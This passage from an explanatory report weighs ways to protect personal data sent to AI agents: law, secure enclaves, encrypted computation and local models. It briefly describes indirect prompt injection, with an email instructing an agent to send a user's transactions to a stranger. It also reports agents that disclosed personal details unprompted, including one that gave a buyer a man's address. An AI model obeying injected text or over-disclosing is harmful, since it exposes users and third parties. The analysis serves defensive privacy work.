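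Governments can also demand the data. Google lists enforceable government requests among its legal grounds for processing Gemini data. Forbes reported in October 2025 that a US warrant had required OpenAI to provide information about a user who had entered particular prompts. The warrant, apparently the first of its kind to become public, was part of an investigation into child sexual abuse material. The same legal power covers any transcript the provider still holds.

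A provider can't hand over data it never received. If Alice's laptop had replaced her balance and her landlord's name with placeholders before sending the statement, a preservation order would have covered only that version. Someone could still obtain a court order for her laptop, but it would have to target Alice herself.

### The case for trusting the provider

Alice already trusts several companies with the same information. Her bank has her transactions, and her email provider probably has a copy of her lease. Adding a large AI company to the list may increase her risk only slightly, especially if that company also runs her email.

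The large providers also have strong reasons to keep their word. Business customers would leave if the AI revealed their documents in its answers to a competitor. In the European Union, serious violations of data-protection law can bring fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Independent auditors examine some of the providers' controls. OpenAI, for example, has completed a SOC 2 audit, a standard review of a company's security and confidentiality practices. It also encrypts stored data. A provider's security team is probably much better at stopping intruders than Alice is at protecting her laptop.

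Proven abuses are few given how many people use these services, but they do happen. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failing to honor parents' requests to delete data. Amazon disputed the claims but agreed to pay $25 million. Regulators caught the alleged violations, but only after they had gone on for years.

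The low number of proven abuses offers limited reassurance because outsiders have no good way to detect them. A dispute in the fall of 2026 illustrates the difficulty. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. The New York Times had reported Anthropic's denial in September, in which the company said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them.

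No public evidence contradicts Anthropic, and two groups searching similar DNA databases could easily find the same thing. But Anthropic holds the records that would settle the matter, such as training data and access logs, so the Copenhagen researchers can't verify its assurance themselves. An audit would help only if it examined those records. This inability to verify is the main weakness of contracts as a privacy measure, and it has led some providers to develop technical guarantees that depend less on trust in the provider.

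### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to practice data minimization, which Alice's agent failed to do when it sent her whole statement for one number. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, also requires organizations to build appropriate safeguards into their systems, taking into account the available technology, the cost and the risks. It gives the example of pseudonymization, which means replacing identifying details so that nobody can link the data to a person without additional information that the organization stores separately.

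Sanitizing data on the device fits these requirements well, but the GDPR doesn't mandate it. A provider could argue that encryption, access controls and early deletion are enough. Minimization also depends on how a company defines its purpose, and *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* points out that companies tend to choose broad purposes, such as "improving services." The paper argues that the user's task should set the limit instead. Under that rule, a company could use Alice's balance to answer her question about rent but would need her permission to use it for anything else.

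The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so Alice has no duties under it when she runs a household errand. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the agent. A business that uses an agent on its customers' records has its own duties, and the provider typically acts as its processor, a company that handles data on the business's instructions.

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle patient data for them. HIPAA generally doesn't apply when Alice gives an agent her own prescription list, but if her clinic uses an agent, the clinic needs a special contract with the provider. Anthropic offers one for its API but excludes Claude Code and all consumer plans. The API rejects requests for most unapproved features.

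HIPAA no longer restricts health data once it has been de-identified, which an organization can do in two ways. The first is to remove 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, phone numbers, account numbers, most geographic details smaller than a state, and all parts of dates except the year. The organization must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. The second is to have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The first method is easy for software to follow, but it can remove information an agent needs for its task, such as the full date needed to schedule an appointment.

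HIPAA allows a de-identified record to contain a code that lets the organization restore the patient's identity later, as long as the code isn't derived from information about the patient and the organization doesn't disclose how to reverse it. A placeholder such as PATIENT_1 would qualify if the clinic kept the key private, but a code made from the patient's initials and birth date would not.

### Are placeholders still personal data?

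Under European law, the answer depends on who holds the data, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *EDPS v SRB* on September 4, 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could link the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data, decided that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

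The Court held that pseudonymized data may not be personal data for a recipient that can't reverse the pseudonymization and has no other realistic way to identify the people, such as comparing it with other information. But the SRB still had the key, so the data remained personal for the SRB. Its duty to name the recipients depended on whether it could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could. The Court also held that a person's opinion is information about that person. It sent the case back to the lower court for the remaining issues. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data the same way as the GDPR.

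Suppose a clinic in Madrid replaces its patients' names with placeholders, keeps the key, and sends the text to a cloud model. The ruling implies that the clinic still has to treat the text as personal data and tell patients who receives it. The provider might be free of those duties, but only if it can't realistically identify the patients from the remaining text. It could identify PATIENT_1 if the record still described a 94-year-old former mayor of a named village.

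Alice's case is different because she uses her own account. The provider has her email address and probably her payment details, so it knows that a question about "my rent" is about her. Even if placeholders replaced every name and amount in the transcript, it would still be personal data about Alice, and she would still have the right to see it and have it deleted.

Placeholders could make a greater legal difference for the other people in Alice's documents. Without the neighbor's name or address, the provider might have no realistic way to identify the person in the hospital. The landlord would be harder to protect, because if Alice's address appeared anywhere in her account or transcript, a public property register might show who owns the building.

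## Can secure hardware or encryption remove the need to trust the provider?

Alice can't check whether a provider keeps its promises about her bank statement. Two technologies could make those promises matter less by stopping the provider from reading the statement. Confidential computing runs the model on hardware that encrypts and isolates the work, which is meant to keep the machine's operator from reading it. Encrypted computation lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. If either one works well enough, Alice has much less reason to sanitize anything. Companies already offer confidential computing, usually with a modest slowdown, but encrypted computation is still far too slow for agents.

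### How confidential computing works

Because a model needs readable text, Alice's statement usually sits unprotected in the server's memory while the model works on it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that the server's operating system, the software that manages its virtual machines, or a person with physical access could read it there. Confidential computing closes this gap with a protected area called an enclave, or trusted execution environment. If Alice's provider used one, her laptop would send the statement only at the last of these steps:

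1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, which even the server's own operating system can't look into. Intel's version of this technology is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.
2. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operating system never holds. Recent Nvidia chips extend the protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, and encrypt the traffic between chips.
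3. While the software loads, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is an attestation.
4. Alice's laptop checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
5. If both are in order, the laptop encrypts the statement so that only the attested virtual machine can open it, and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

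Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes secure enclaves as separating three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. Alice therefore moves much of her trust from the provider to the manufacturer, which has no obvious use for her bank statement.

Alice also has to trust the software inside the enclave. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains that attestation proves which code the server loaded but doesn't prove that the code is correct. If the approved software copied every prompt to a log file outside the enclave, the attestation would still be valid. Somebody has to inspect the software, and Alice's laptop has to check that it is talking to the inspected version. Apple and Google both use public records to make it hard to swap in a different version unnoticed.

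### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding tasks, including those in which an agent uses tools, would run on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud.

Apple kept the same five requirements for the new system. The servers may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterward. Technical mechanisms must enforce this without relying on company policy. Staff must have no special access to a running server, even to fix a fault. An attacker must not be able to single out one person's requests, and outside researchers must be able to verify that the system meets the other four requirements.

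The extension combines Intel's TDX, Nvidia's confidential computing and Google's Titan security chip. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, and for components that could leak user data if compromised, it requires attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors. Google owns the machines and guards the buildings, but Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. This division makes it harder for either company to read Alice's data alone, although a dishonest Apple could still approve malicious software. Publishing the software would give researchers a chance to detect this.

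Apple planned to add the protections gradually during a preview that summer and publish an updated security guide later in the year. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, observed that until Apple opened the new arrangement to outside inspection, people would largely have to take the company's word that it was secure. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, described Google's contribution to that inspection, an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the virtual machines.

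### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's equivalent runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes AMD enclaves for the ordinary processors and a "hardened" platform for the TPUs, with properties comparable to an enclave's. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on Google's first confidential TPU, which also depends on AMD processors.

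Requests reach Google through third-party relays that hide the user's IP address. A separate server checks that the device is allowed to use the service and gives it an anonymous token, so the user's identity doesn't travel with the request. NCC Group, a security firm that reviewed the system in 2025, found that the timing of traffic through the relay could unmask users under certain conditions (The Hacker News, 2025). Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

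In the 2025 version, Google's internal systems checked the servers and gave a secret key to those that passed. A user's device then checked that the server held this key. Google published fingerprints of the software, but it had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, which it listed as future work.

The system also forgot everything at the end of a task, which limits what an assistant can do. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), published on September 23, presents a way to keep data between sessions. According to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google will encrypt the stored memory and keep the keys only on the user's devices. When the model needs the memory, the device will connect to an enclave, which will temporarily decrypt the data, process the request,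 save anything new and encrypt everything again. Google described this as a capability for future products. It also published a new technical brief, a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit.

| Promise | Apple on Google's cloud | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| The server runs approved software | The device checks, and Apple has promised to publish all the software | The device checks, and Google publishes a record of the software |
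| Staff can't read a running request | Researchers can look for a way in, with access to live test servers | An outside auditor has reviewed the system |
| Nothing personal remains afterward | Researchers can look for code that keeps data | An auditor can check the design, though the new memory will deliberately keep some data |
| Nobody has tampered with the machine | Apple records every machine, but users can't inspect them | Users rely on Google's physical security |

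Few users could carry out any of these checks themselves, Florian Schaub of the University of Michigan told Sullivan, but opening the system to researchers and regulators at least makes outside validation possible. An expert with no ties to the company can look for evidence that a promise made to Alice is false, which an ordinary retention policy doesn't let them do.

Businesses have other options. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing in September 2026 to a service that runs its models for individual business customers. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the models, so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data.

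### What does it cost in speed?

A provider is unlikely to protect every request if doing so halves the number of requests its GPUs can handle. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on Nvidia's B200 chips by running the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their throughput, while standard configurations of popular software lost 30 to 40 percent.

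The loss comes mainly from communication, and almost none comes from the GPU's calculations. The processor has to encrypt each command it sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In a simulation of one step of text generation, the processor sent 181 commands, and the protection increased the time from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. When the researchers bundled the commands so that the GPU could run them as a single unit, the step took 2.59 milliseconds with protection and 2.50 without.

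*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports larger slowdowns on Nvidia's newer B300. Text generation slowed by 13 to 22 percent on models that use all their parameters for every word, and by up to 25 percent on models that use only some of them. Again, the GPU's calculations were almost unaffected. The difference between the two studies probably comes more from software and settings than from the chips, and Confidential.ai has a commercial reason to look for the best configuration.

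The overhead for agents may be toward the high end of the range. Asad and Grunseid found that it was highest when the model read a lot of text and wrote little, as happens when an agent reads a bank statement and returns a short tool call. Servers often save intermediate calculations from earlier steps to avoid reprocessing the whole transcript. On the B300, loading those calculations back onto the GPU took 131 percent longer with protection on. Even so, a provider could make up for a 25 percent loss by buying more chips, so speed is a weak reason to reject confidential computing.

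### TEE.fail and physical attacks

On October 28, 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed a more serious problem, an attack called TEE.fail. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker with physical access to a server can place a device between its memory and processor and watch the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000, mostly from secondhand parts.

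The attack works because the processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data written to the same place in memory produces the same encrypted value each time, so an observer can gradually work out what some of the values stand for. The researchers used this weakness to extract the secret attestation-signing keys from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign an attestation for a machine that has no protection. In the five steps above, Alice's laptop would receive a valid signature and an approved measurement, then send her statement to a machine whose owner could read it. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running programs outside any enclave, and extracted signing keys from software running in an AMD enclave.

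AMD and Intel consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' defenses. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves an earlier statement to the same effect unchanged. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix requires hardware changes.

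How much this matters to Alice depends on who has the machine. A stranger can't easily get to a machine in a large data center. The company that runs the data center could carry out the attack, but several employees would probably have to take part or ignore it. The danger is greater with small or unknown operators, because attestation normally proves that a chip is genuine without showing where it is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that someone could run Google's published startup software for confidential virtual machines on an Intel machine in a basement and produce an attestation that looks just like one from Google's cloud.

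Responses in 2026 have therefore concentrated on identifying the machine and its owner. In July, three Intel engineers published a draft standard for a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named company (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a similar check that a virtual machine is on a cloud company's premises. Apple's record of Google machines could serve the same purpose, since a device could refuse any machine that isn't in it. These measures would rule out the machine in the basement, but the cloud company could still attack its own hardware, so Alice still has to trust it not to.

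The Ritual engineer thinks that legal pressure and malicious insiders who alter the startup software are more realistic threats in a large data center than memory tampering. The same post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple in 2025. Glaze sees the technology's purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive," and thinks it is a mistake to expect the technology to remove all need to trust the host. This aim is more modest than the marketing suggests, but it still addresses many of the risks of relying on a provider's ordinary promises.

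### Can a model work on encrypted data?

With homomorphic encryption, Alice wouldn't have to trust the hardware with readable data. Her laptop would encrypt her balance of $1,234 and her rent of $1,000, and the server would subtract the encrypted rent from the encrypted balance without decrypting either. Only the laptop could decrypt the result, $234. An attacker who watched every part of the server would learn neither amount.

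Multi-party computation achieves something similar by splitting the data into shares and sending them to different servers. The laptop could split the balance into 5,021 and −3,787, and the rent into −2,460 and 3,460. The first server gets 5,021 and −2,460 and subtracts to get 7,481. The second gets −3,787 and 3,460 and subtracts to get −7,247. Each server's numbers look random on their own, but the two results add up to 234. Real systems choose the numbers so that a single share reveals nothing. Anyone who combined the shares could recover the data, so Alice would have to trust the companies running the servers not to cooperate against her.

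Subtraction is easy in both methods, but a language model also needs billions of multiplications and other operations that are much harder. With homomorphic encryption, the server can do only a limited number of multiplications before it has to refresh the encrypted data, which is slow. In *Cerium* (2025), Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, needed 5,890 refreshes to process a prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. This took 43 seconds on eight Nvidia B200 chips, compared with 0.02 seconds on one chip without encryption.

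The newest published result, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), processed a prompt of the same length with the same model in 21.6 seconds on eight cheaper Nvidia chips. That time covers only reading the prompt. Writing the answer takes much longer because the model produces it one token at a time.

Many systems also need the user's device to take part after every token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, October 2026) removes this requirement, so the device can send a prompt and go offline until the answer is ready. The paper tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 model far less capable than any current assistant. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds on one Nvidia H100, and generating each token took 544 seconds. At that speed, a 50-token tool call would take more than seven hours, and Alice's agent needed two tool calls and an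 answer.

Multi-party computation can also be slow. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check on AI providers, cites a system from several years ago that took about five minutes per token to run a 7-billion-parameter model on three servers. The survey rates encrypted computation as the strongest protection it covers, but the provider has to agree to run it. Newer systems such as *FuseFSS* (2026) use two servers, each with a GPU, and still assume that both servers follow the protocol.

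This field is improving quickly, and *Maverick* (2026) already describes private inference as practical when a device delegates a model's matrix-vector multiplications to a server. But an agent's transcript can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the best agents use models far larger than Llama-3-8B. At the speeds above, encrypted computation might suit a short classification task that can wait, but it is too slow to run an agent.

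### Who can read the data, and how much does the model need?

Secure hardware is therefore the more realistic alternative to sanitizing. *PlanTwin*, which proposes that the cloud model plan from an abstract description of the user's data, objects to relying on secure hardware alone because an enclave controls who can read the data, but not how much of it the model needs to see. If Alice's agent sends her whole statement to an enclave to answer a question that requires only two numbers, the enclave protects the statement, but the model still receives all of it.

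The distinction is correct, but it doesn't show that the extra data does any harm. Suppose the enclave is secure, its software has no faults, and the server erases everything after each request. Then the provider has no statement for an intruder to steal, an employee to read or a court to demand, and it can't train a model on the statement. The enclave doesn't need the name of Alice's psychotherapist, but under these assumptions sending it makes little practical difference, because nobody learns anything from it.

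The remaining harm comes from what the agent does with the data. As Sullivan explains, encryption can't stop an assistant from misusing the access it has. An email or a web page can contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction, a problem known as indirect prompt injection. For example, a message in Alice's inbox might contain an instruction to send a list of her recent transactions to a stranger. Even if the enclave ran exactly the approved model, the model might follow the instruction, and Alice's laptop would send the list. The programmer Simon Willison warns of this danger in any assistant that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out, all of which an agent in an enclave can still do.

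Removing data helps here because the model can't pass on transactions it never received. Replacing data with placeholders helps less, because the laptop would restore the real values before sending the message unless it had a rule about who may receive each one.

Agents also disclose too much when nobody is attacking them. The agents that Cheong and colleagues tested put unneeded personal details into web forms, and Muse gave a buyer Matt Robb's address without asking Robb. An enclave would not have prevented either disclosure, because the agents disclosed the information through actions they were able to take.

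The assumption that the server keeps nothing is also becoming less realistic, because people want assistants that remember them. Google's planned memory feature would protect stored data from Google, but the enclave would still decrypt it for later tasks. An old detail could then end up in a request that doesn't need it, much as client-meeting times ended up in a restaurant request in Seeam and colleagues' example.

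Sanitizing also limits the damage if the enclave fails. TEE.fail showed that an attestation can be false, and ordinary software faults are probably more common than physical attacks. An attacker who got into the server would find two amounts instead of a month of Alice's personal data. This protection has to be weighed against failed tasks and extra work on the device.

For some tasks, an enclave is clearly better than sanitizing. If Alice wants help writing a difficult letter to her psychotherapist, removing the sensitive content would leave the model with nothing to work on. The same is true when she asks what a rash in a photograph might be. Sanitizing has the practical advantage of working with any provider that accepts text from her laptop, whereas an enclave is available only if the provider builds one and offers a good enough model in it.

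### Combining the two

Sanitizing and secure enclaves work well together because they fail in different ways. Alice's laptop could remove what is plainly irrelevant, such as the neighbor's illness, and send the rest only to a server that passes the attestation check. Since the enclave would protect whatever the laptop missed, the laptop could leave in some doubtful details and avoid some of the errors that heavy sanitizing causes. It would still control which real values go into outgoing messages.

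An enclave could also do the sanitizing. This would suit cloud-based agents like Muse, because the mail they handle may never pass through the user's phone. A small program in the enclave could receive the mail, replace the sensitive values and pass the result to a more capable model outside. This program would be much simpler than a system that serves a large model, so outsiders could inspect it more easily, but the user would again depend on the hardware to keep the original mail private.

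## Why not run the whole agent on the device?

If Alice's laptop ran the model as well as the tools, her bank statement would never go to a model provider, so she wouldn't need a contract, an enclave or a filter to protect it there. This arrangement is called local-only execution. *LOCAL* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives privacy as the main reason for the growing interest in running models on consumer hardware.

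Running the whole agent on the device would completely stop the leak to the provider. It wouldn't stop the agent from telling a buyer where Matt Robb lives. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgenTEE* that an agent on the user's own device is also vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in emails and documents.

The obstacle is the model's size. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, have to fit in the device's memory. Seven billion parameters at 16 bits each take up about 14 gigabytes (GB), more than half the memory of a 24 GB graphics card. Storing each parameter in 4 bits cuts this to 3.5 GB, usually with some loss of quality. The device also needs memory for a cache of calculations about the text the model has already read, and this cache grows with the transcript. A personal device therefore has to run a much smaller model than a data center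 can.

### The AgBench comparison

In *AgBench*, Han and Saikumar (2026) measured the practical drawbacks of running the whole agent on the device, using 60 tasks from three existing tests of AI agents. The tasks include adding up food sales in a spreadsheet, counting job applicants who lack one qualification, making charts, looking up facts online and repairing broken software. Each task came with its own files and an automatic check of the result, and the agent had two hours to finish it.

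The local model was Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, and the cloud model was DeepSeek V4 Flash. The tools always ran on the user's machine. Han and Saikumar tested four ways of using the models:

- Local-only: the local model does everything.
- Cloud-only: the cloud model chooses every action, as in most current agents.
- Cloud-led: the cloud model directs the task and delegates stages of it to the local model.
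- Local-led: the local model directs the task and consults the cloud model when it needs help.

To measure exposure, they identified 527 sensitive items in the instructions and files, such as personal identifiers, passwords and confidential business figures. They then used another model to search for these items in everything the cloud model had received, and checked the matches by hand. They counted each item once, however often the agent sent it.

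They ran the tasks on two machines, a workstation with an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card and a compact computer with an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 processor. The workstation produced these results when it ran one task at a time:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved, out of 60 | Sensitive items sent to the cloud model | Mean time per task | Cloud fees for all 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 35 | 0% | 7.01 minutes | $0 |
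| Cloud-only | 50 | 76% | 2.07 minutes | $0.68 |
| Cloud-led | 39 | 71% | 15.80 minutes | $0.74 |
| Local-led | 44 | 22% | 6.75 minutes | $0.80 |

The times cover only the 29 tasks that all four arrangements solved, so they leave out the hardest ones. The fees are too small to matter to most users, and they exclude the cost of the workstation and its electricity.

The fully local agent solved 15 fewer tasks than the cloud-only agent. Almost half of that gap came from the 12 complex terminal tasks, such as debugging a program, where the local model solved 4 and the cloud model solved 11. The local model did much better at analyzing files, solving 9 of 12 tasks. File analysis is closer to what Alice wants from an agent, and her rent question is easier than many of these tasks.

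The gap between local-only and cloud-led is less certain. When Han and Saikumar repeated the workstation tests twice, local-only solved 35 and 41 tasks, while cloud-led solved 38 and 39. Cloud-only and local-led stayed ahead of both in all three runs.

DeepSeek V4 Flash is also inexpensive, at 14 cents per million tokens of new input, so the gap between running the agent only on the device and using the strongest cloud models is probably wider than 15 tasks.

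### Why the cloud-led agent exposed so much

Cloud-led execution moved much of the work onto the user's machine but reduced exposure by only 5 percentage points. The cloud model still needs information about the files to decide what to do next and to judge whether each stage succeeded.

Han and Saikumar told the cloud model to inspect any files relevant to planning or checking, including the original input, and gave it tools to open and search them. The local model ran the commands and made the changes, then sent back a short report with the locations of its results, which the cloud model could also open. Han and Saikumar asked both models to keep their messages short, but did not ask them to withhold personal details.

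Suppose Alice's agent worked this way. The cloud model would send her laptop an instruction to find the closing balance, and the laptop would return $1,234. But the cloud model might then open the statement to check for other payments, which would send the whole statement to the provider.

Stricter instructions could forbid the cloud model to open files, but it would then have to rely on the weaker model's results without checking them. None of the four arrangements sanitized what it sent, so the 71 percent figure does not apply to designs such as *PAAC* (Yuan and colleagues), which puts a cloud model in charge but replaces sensitive values first.

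The cloud-led agent was also the slowest, because the cloud model kept sending the local model work that took it a long time. In one task on the AMD machine, correcting the titles and artists in a set of music files, the local model spent 93.5 minutes on preliminary checks before changing anything, and the task then ran out of time.

### Why the local-led agent exposed less

A local-led agent can finish a task without contacting the cloud. Alice's laptop could read the statement, find the rent in her messages and do the subtraction. If it couldn't determine how to treat a payment due on the 30th, it could send the cloud model a general question about pending payments without mentioning her balance.

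*AgBench* did not require such discretion. Its software automatically sent the cloud model a review request, including recent tool outputs, whenever a check failed or the local model's answer hit its length limit. The cloud model could also open the task's files, as it could in the cloud-led arrangement. By contrast, in the local-led design that Seeam and colleagues describe, the cloud model has access only to the text the device sends it. They warn, though, that such designs reduce exposure to the cloud without eliminating it.

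The 22 percent figure depends heavily on a few tasks. All 527 sensitive items come from 15 of the 60 tasks, and the music-file task alone contains 124 of them, nearly a quarter. One request for help with that task could double the local-led agent's exposure. On the AMD machine, where the local-led agent also solved 44 tasks, its exposure was 13 percent. Only success and speed were reported for the repeat runs, so it isn't clear how much exposure varies by chance.

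Most of the sensitive items were also in tasks that suit a local model. The file-analysis tasks contain 240 of them, while the complex terminal tasks, where the local model struggled most, contain only 10. A local-led agent asks for help when it gets stuck, so it would probably expose more if its user's hardest tasks were also the most private. Alice's rent question is easy, but a dispute with her health insurer might be both difficult and full of medical details.

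An agent can also expose little data because it fails. When the workstation ran eight tasks at once, the local-led agent exposed none of the sensitive items, but it solved only 7 tasks. Han and Saikumar suggest that some tasks failed before the agent had shared anything. Such failures are unlikely to explain much of the low exposure when tasks ran one at a time, since the local-led agent solved more of those tasks than the local-only agent did.

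### Running several tasks at once

Local-only execution also solved fewer tasks when the workstation ran eight at once, dropping from 35 to 12, while cloud-only execution dropped only from 50 to 48. The main cause was a lack of memory. The local model uses about 6 bits per parameter, so its 27 billion parameters occupy at least 20 GB of the graphics card's 32 GB. The remaining memory held a cache of 65,536 tokens, which is the limit for a single agent, but eight agents had to share it. In 32 of the 60 tasks, the agent failed because it ran out of room for its transcript.

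The AMD machine could give its graphics processor 96 GB, enough for a cache eight times as large. The machine had no such errors, but it was slower, and 20 tasks timed out. Its local-only score fell from 31 to 22.

Someone who gives an agent one task at a time can mostly ignore these figures. They matter more to a household or small office that wants several agents to share one computer, and to anyone whose agent splits a job among copies of itself.

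### Phones

Both of these machines are far more powerful than a phone. *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026) tested smaller models on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent controls simulated apps by writing code. No model with fewer than 5 billion parameters solved more than 5.9 percent of the tasks, and those with fewer than 2 billion solved none.

A model with 12 billion parameters reached 73 percent, but its parameters take up about 6 GB even at 4 bits each. A phone would also need memory for the cache, the operating system and any open apps, and running the whole agent would use a lot of battery power. Radovič and colleagues conclude that small models aren't yet ready to "drive" an agent, though they can answer narrow questions within a task.

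Dong and Jiang (2026), in *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, ran a 4-billion-parameter model on a Xiaomi 17, a recent high-end phone. In their best setup, the phone's AI chip read about 898 tokens per second but wrote only about 20, so an agent that writes out its reasoning before every tap is very slow. Their system instead gives the model a lettered list of possible actions and checks which letter the model rates as most likely. The model writes a short explanation only if the choice is uncertain.

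This cut the time per step from 34.8 to 5.2 seconds compared with an agent that wrote out its reasoning. It also raised the success rate on AndroidWorld's easy tasks from 13.1 to 37.7 percent, perhaps because the model could no longer produce an invalid action. But on the medium and hard tasks, the success rate was only 7.3 percent. Overall, the agent on the phone solved about 23 percent of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, whereas Claude Code with a cloud model completed 71.8 percent of the tasks in Gu and colleagues' command-line tests.

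At 5.2 seconds per step, a 20-step task would take less than two minutes, a wait many people would accept in return for privacy. Speed is therefore no longer the main problem for agents that work from a text description of the screen. Dong and Jiang attribute the poor results on harder tasks to the small model's limited reasoning and planning.

Some agents use screenshots, and the phone took more than 80 seconds to process one at close to full resolution. Shrinking the image reduced this to a few seconds but removed details the agent needed in order to tap in the right place.

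### Will local models soon be good enough?

These results might soon be out of date. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold per year. Answering PhD-level science questions with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. If costs keep falling this quickly, a model capable enough for Alice might soon fit on her phone, and sanitizing would be a temporary fix.

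The estimate tracks the price of using a model, not the memory the model needs. Prices can fall because companies compete harder or data centers use better chips, neither of which makes a model fit on a phone. The price decline also slows, from 75-fold per year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold per year two years later. The five benchmarks in the estimate cover mathematics, science and games, and none tests an agent on personal errands.

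More direct evidence also shows that local models are improving rapidly. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared them with the best cloud models on everyday chat and reasoning questions. The best local model did at least as well on 23.2 percent of questions in 2023 and 71.3 percent in 2025, according to a summary by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*. Choosing the most suitable local model for each question raised the share to nearly 90 percent in 2026.

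An agent has to get many steps right in a row, which is harder than answering one question. If a model chose correctly at 95 percent of steps, and any mistake ruined the task, it would complete 36 percent of 20-step tasks (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but it helps explain why a model that does well in chat can do badly as an agent.

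Still, smaller models are improving as agents too. In Radovič and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters solved 81 percent of AppWorld's standard tasks, while the older Qwen 3.5 with 122 billion solved 57 percent. The older model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, so the total parameter counts exaggerate its advantage. But the newer model needs far less memory and can run on a good workstation.

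In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one RTX 5090, a graphics card that then cost less than $2,500, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

The usual reply is that the best cloud models will also have improved, and people will want what those models can do. A lag of 6 to 12 months matters more because AI progress is fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold per year, while the price of running the most advanced models rises 3- to 18-fold. The most capable models are therefore using more computing power even as older abilities become cheap.

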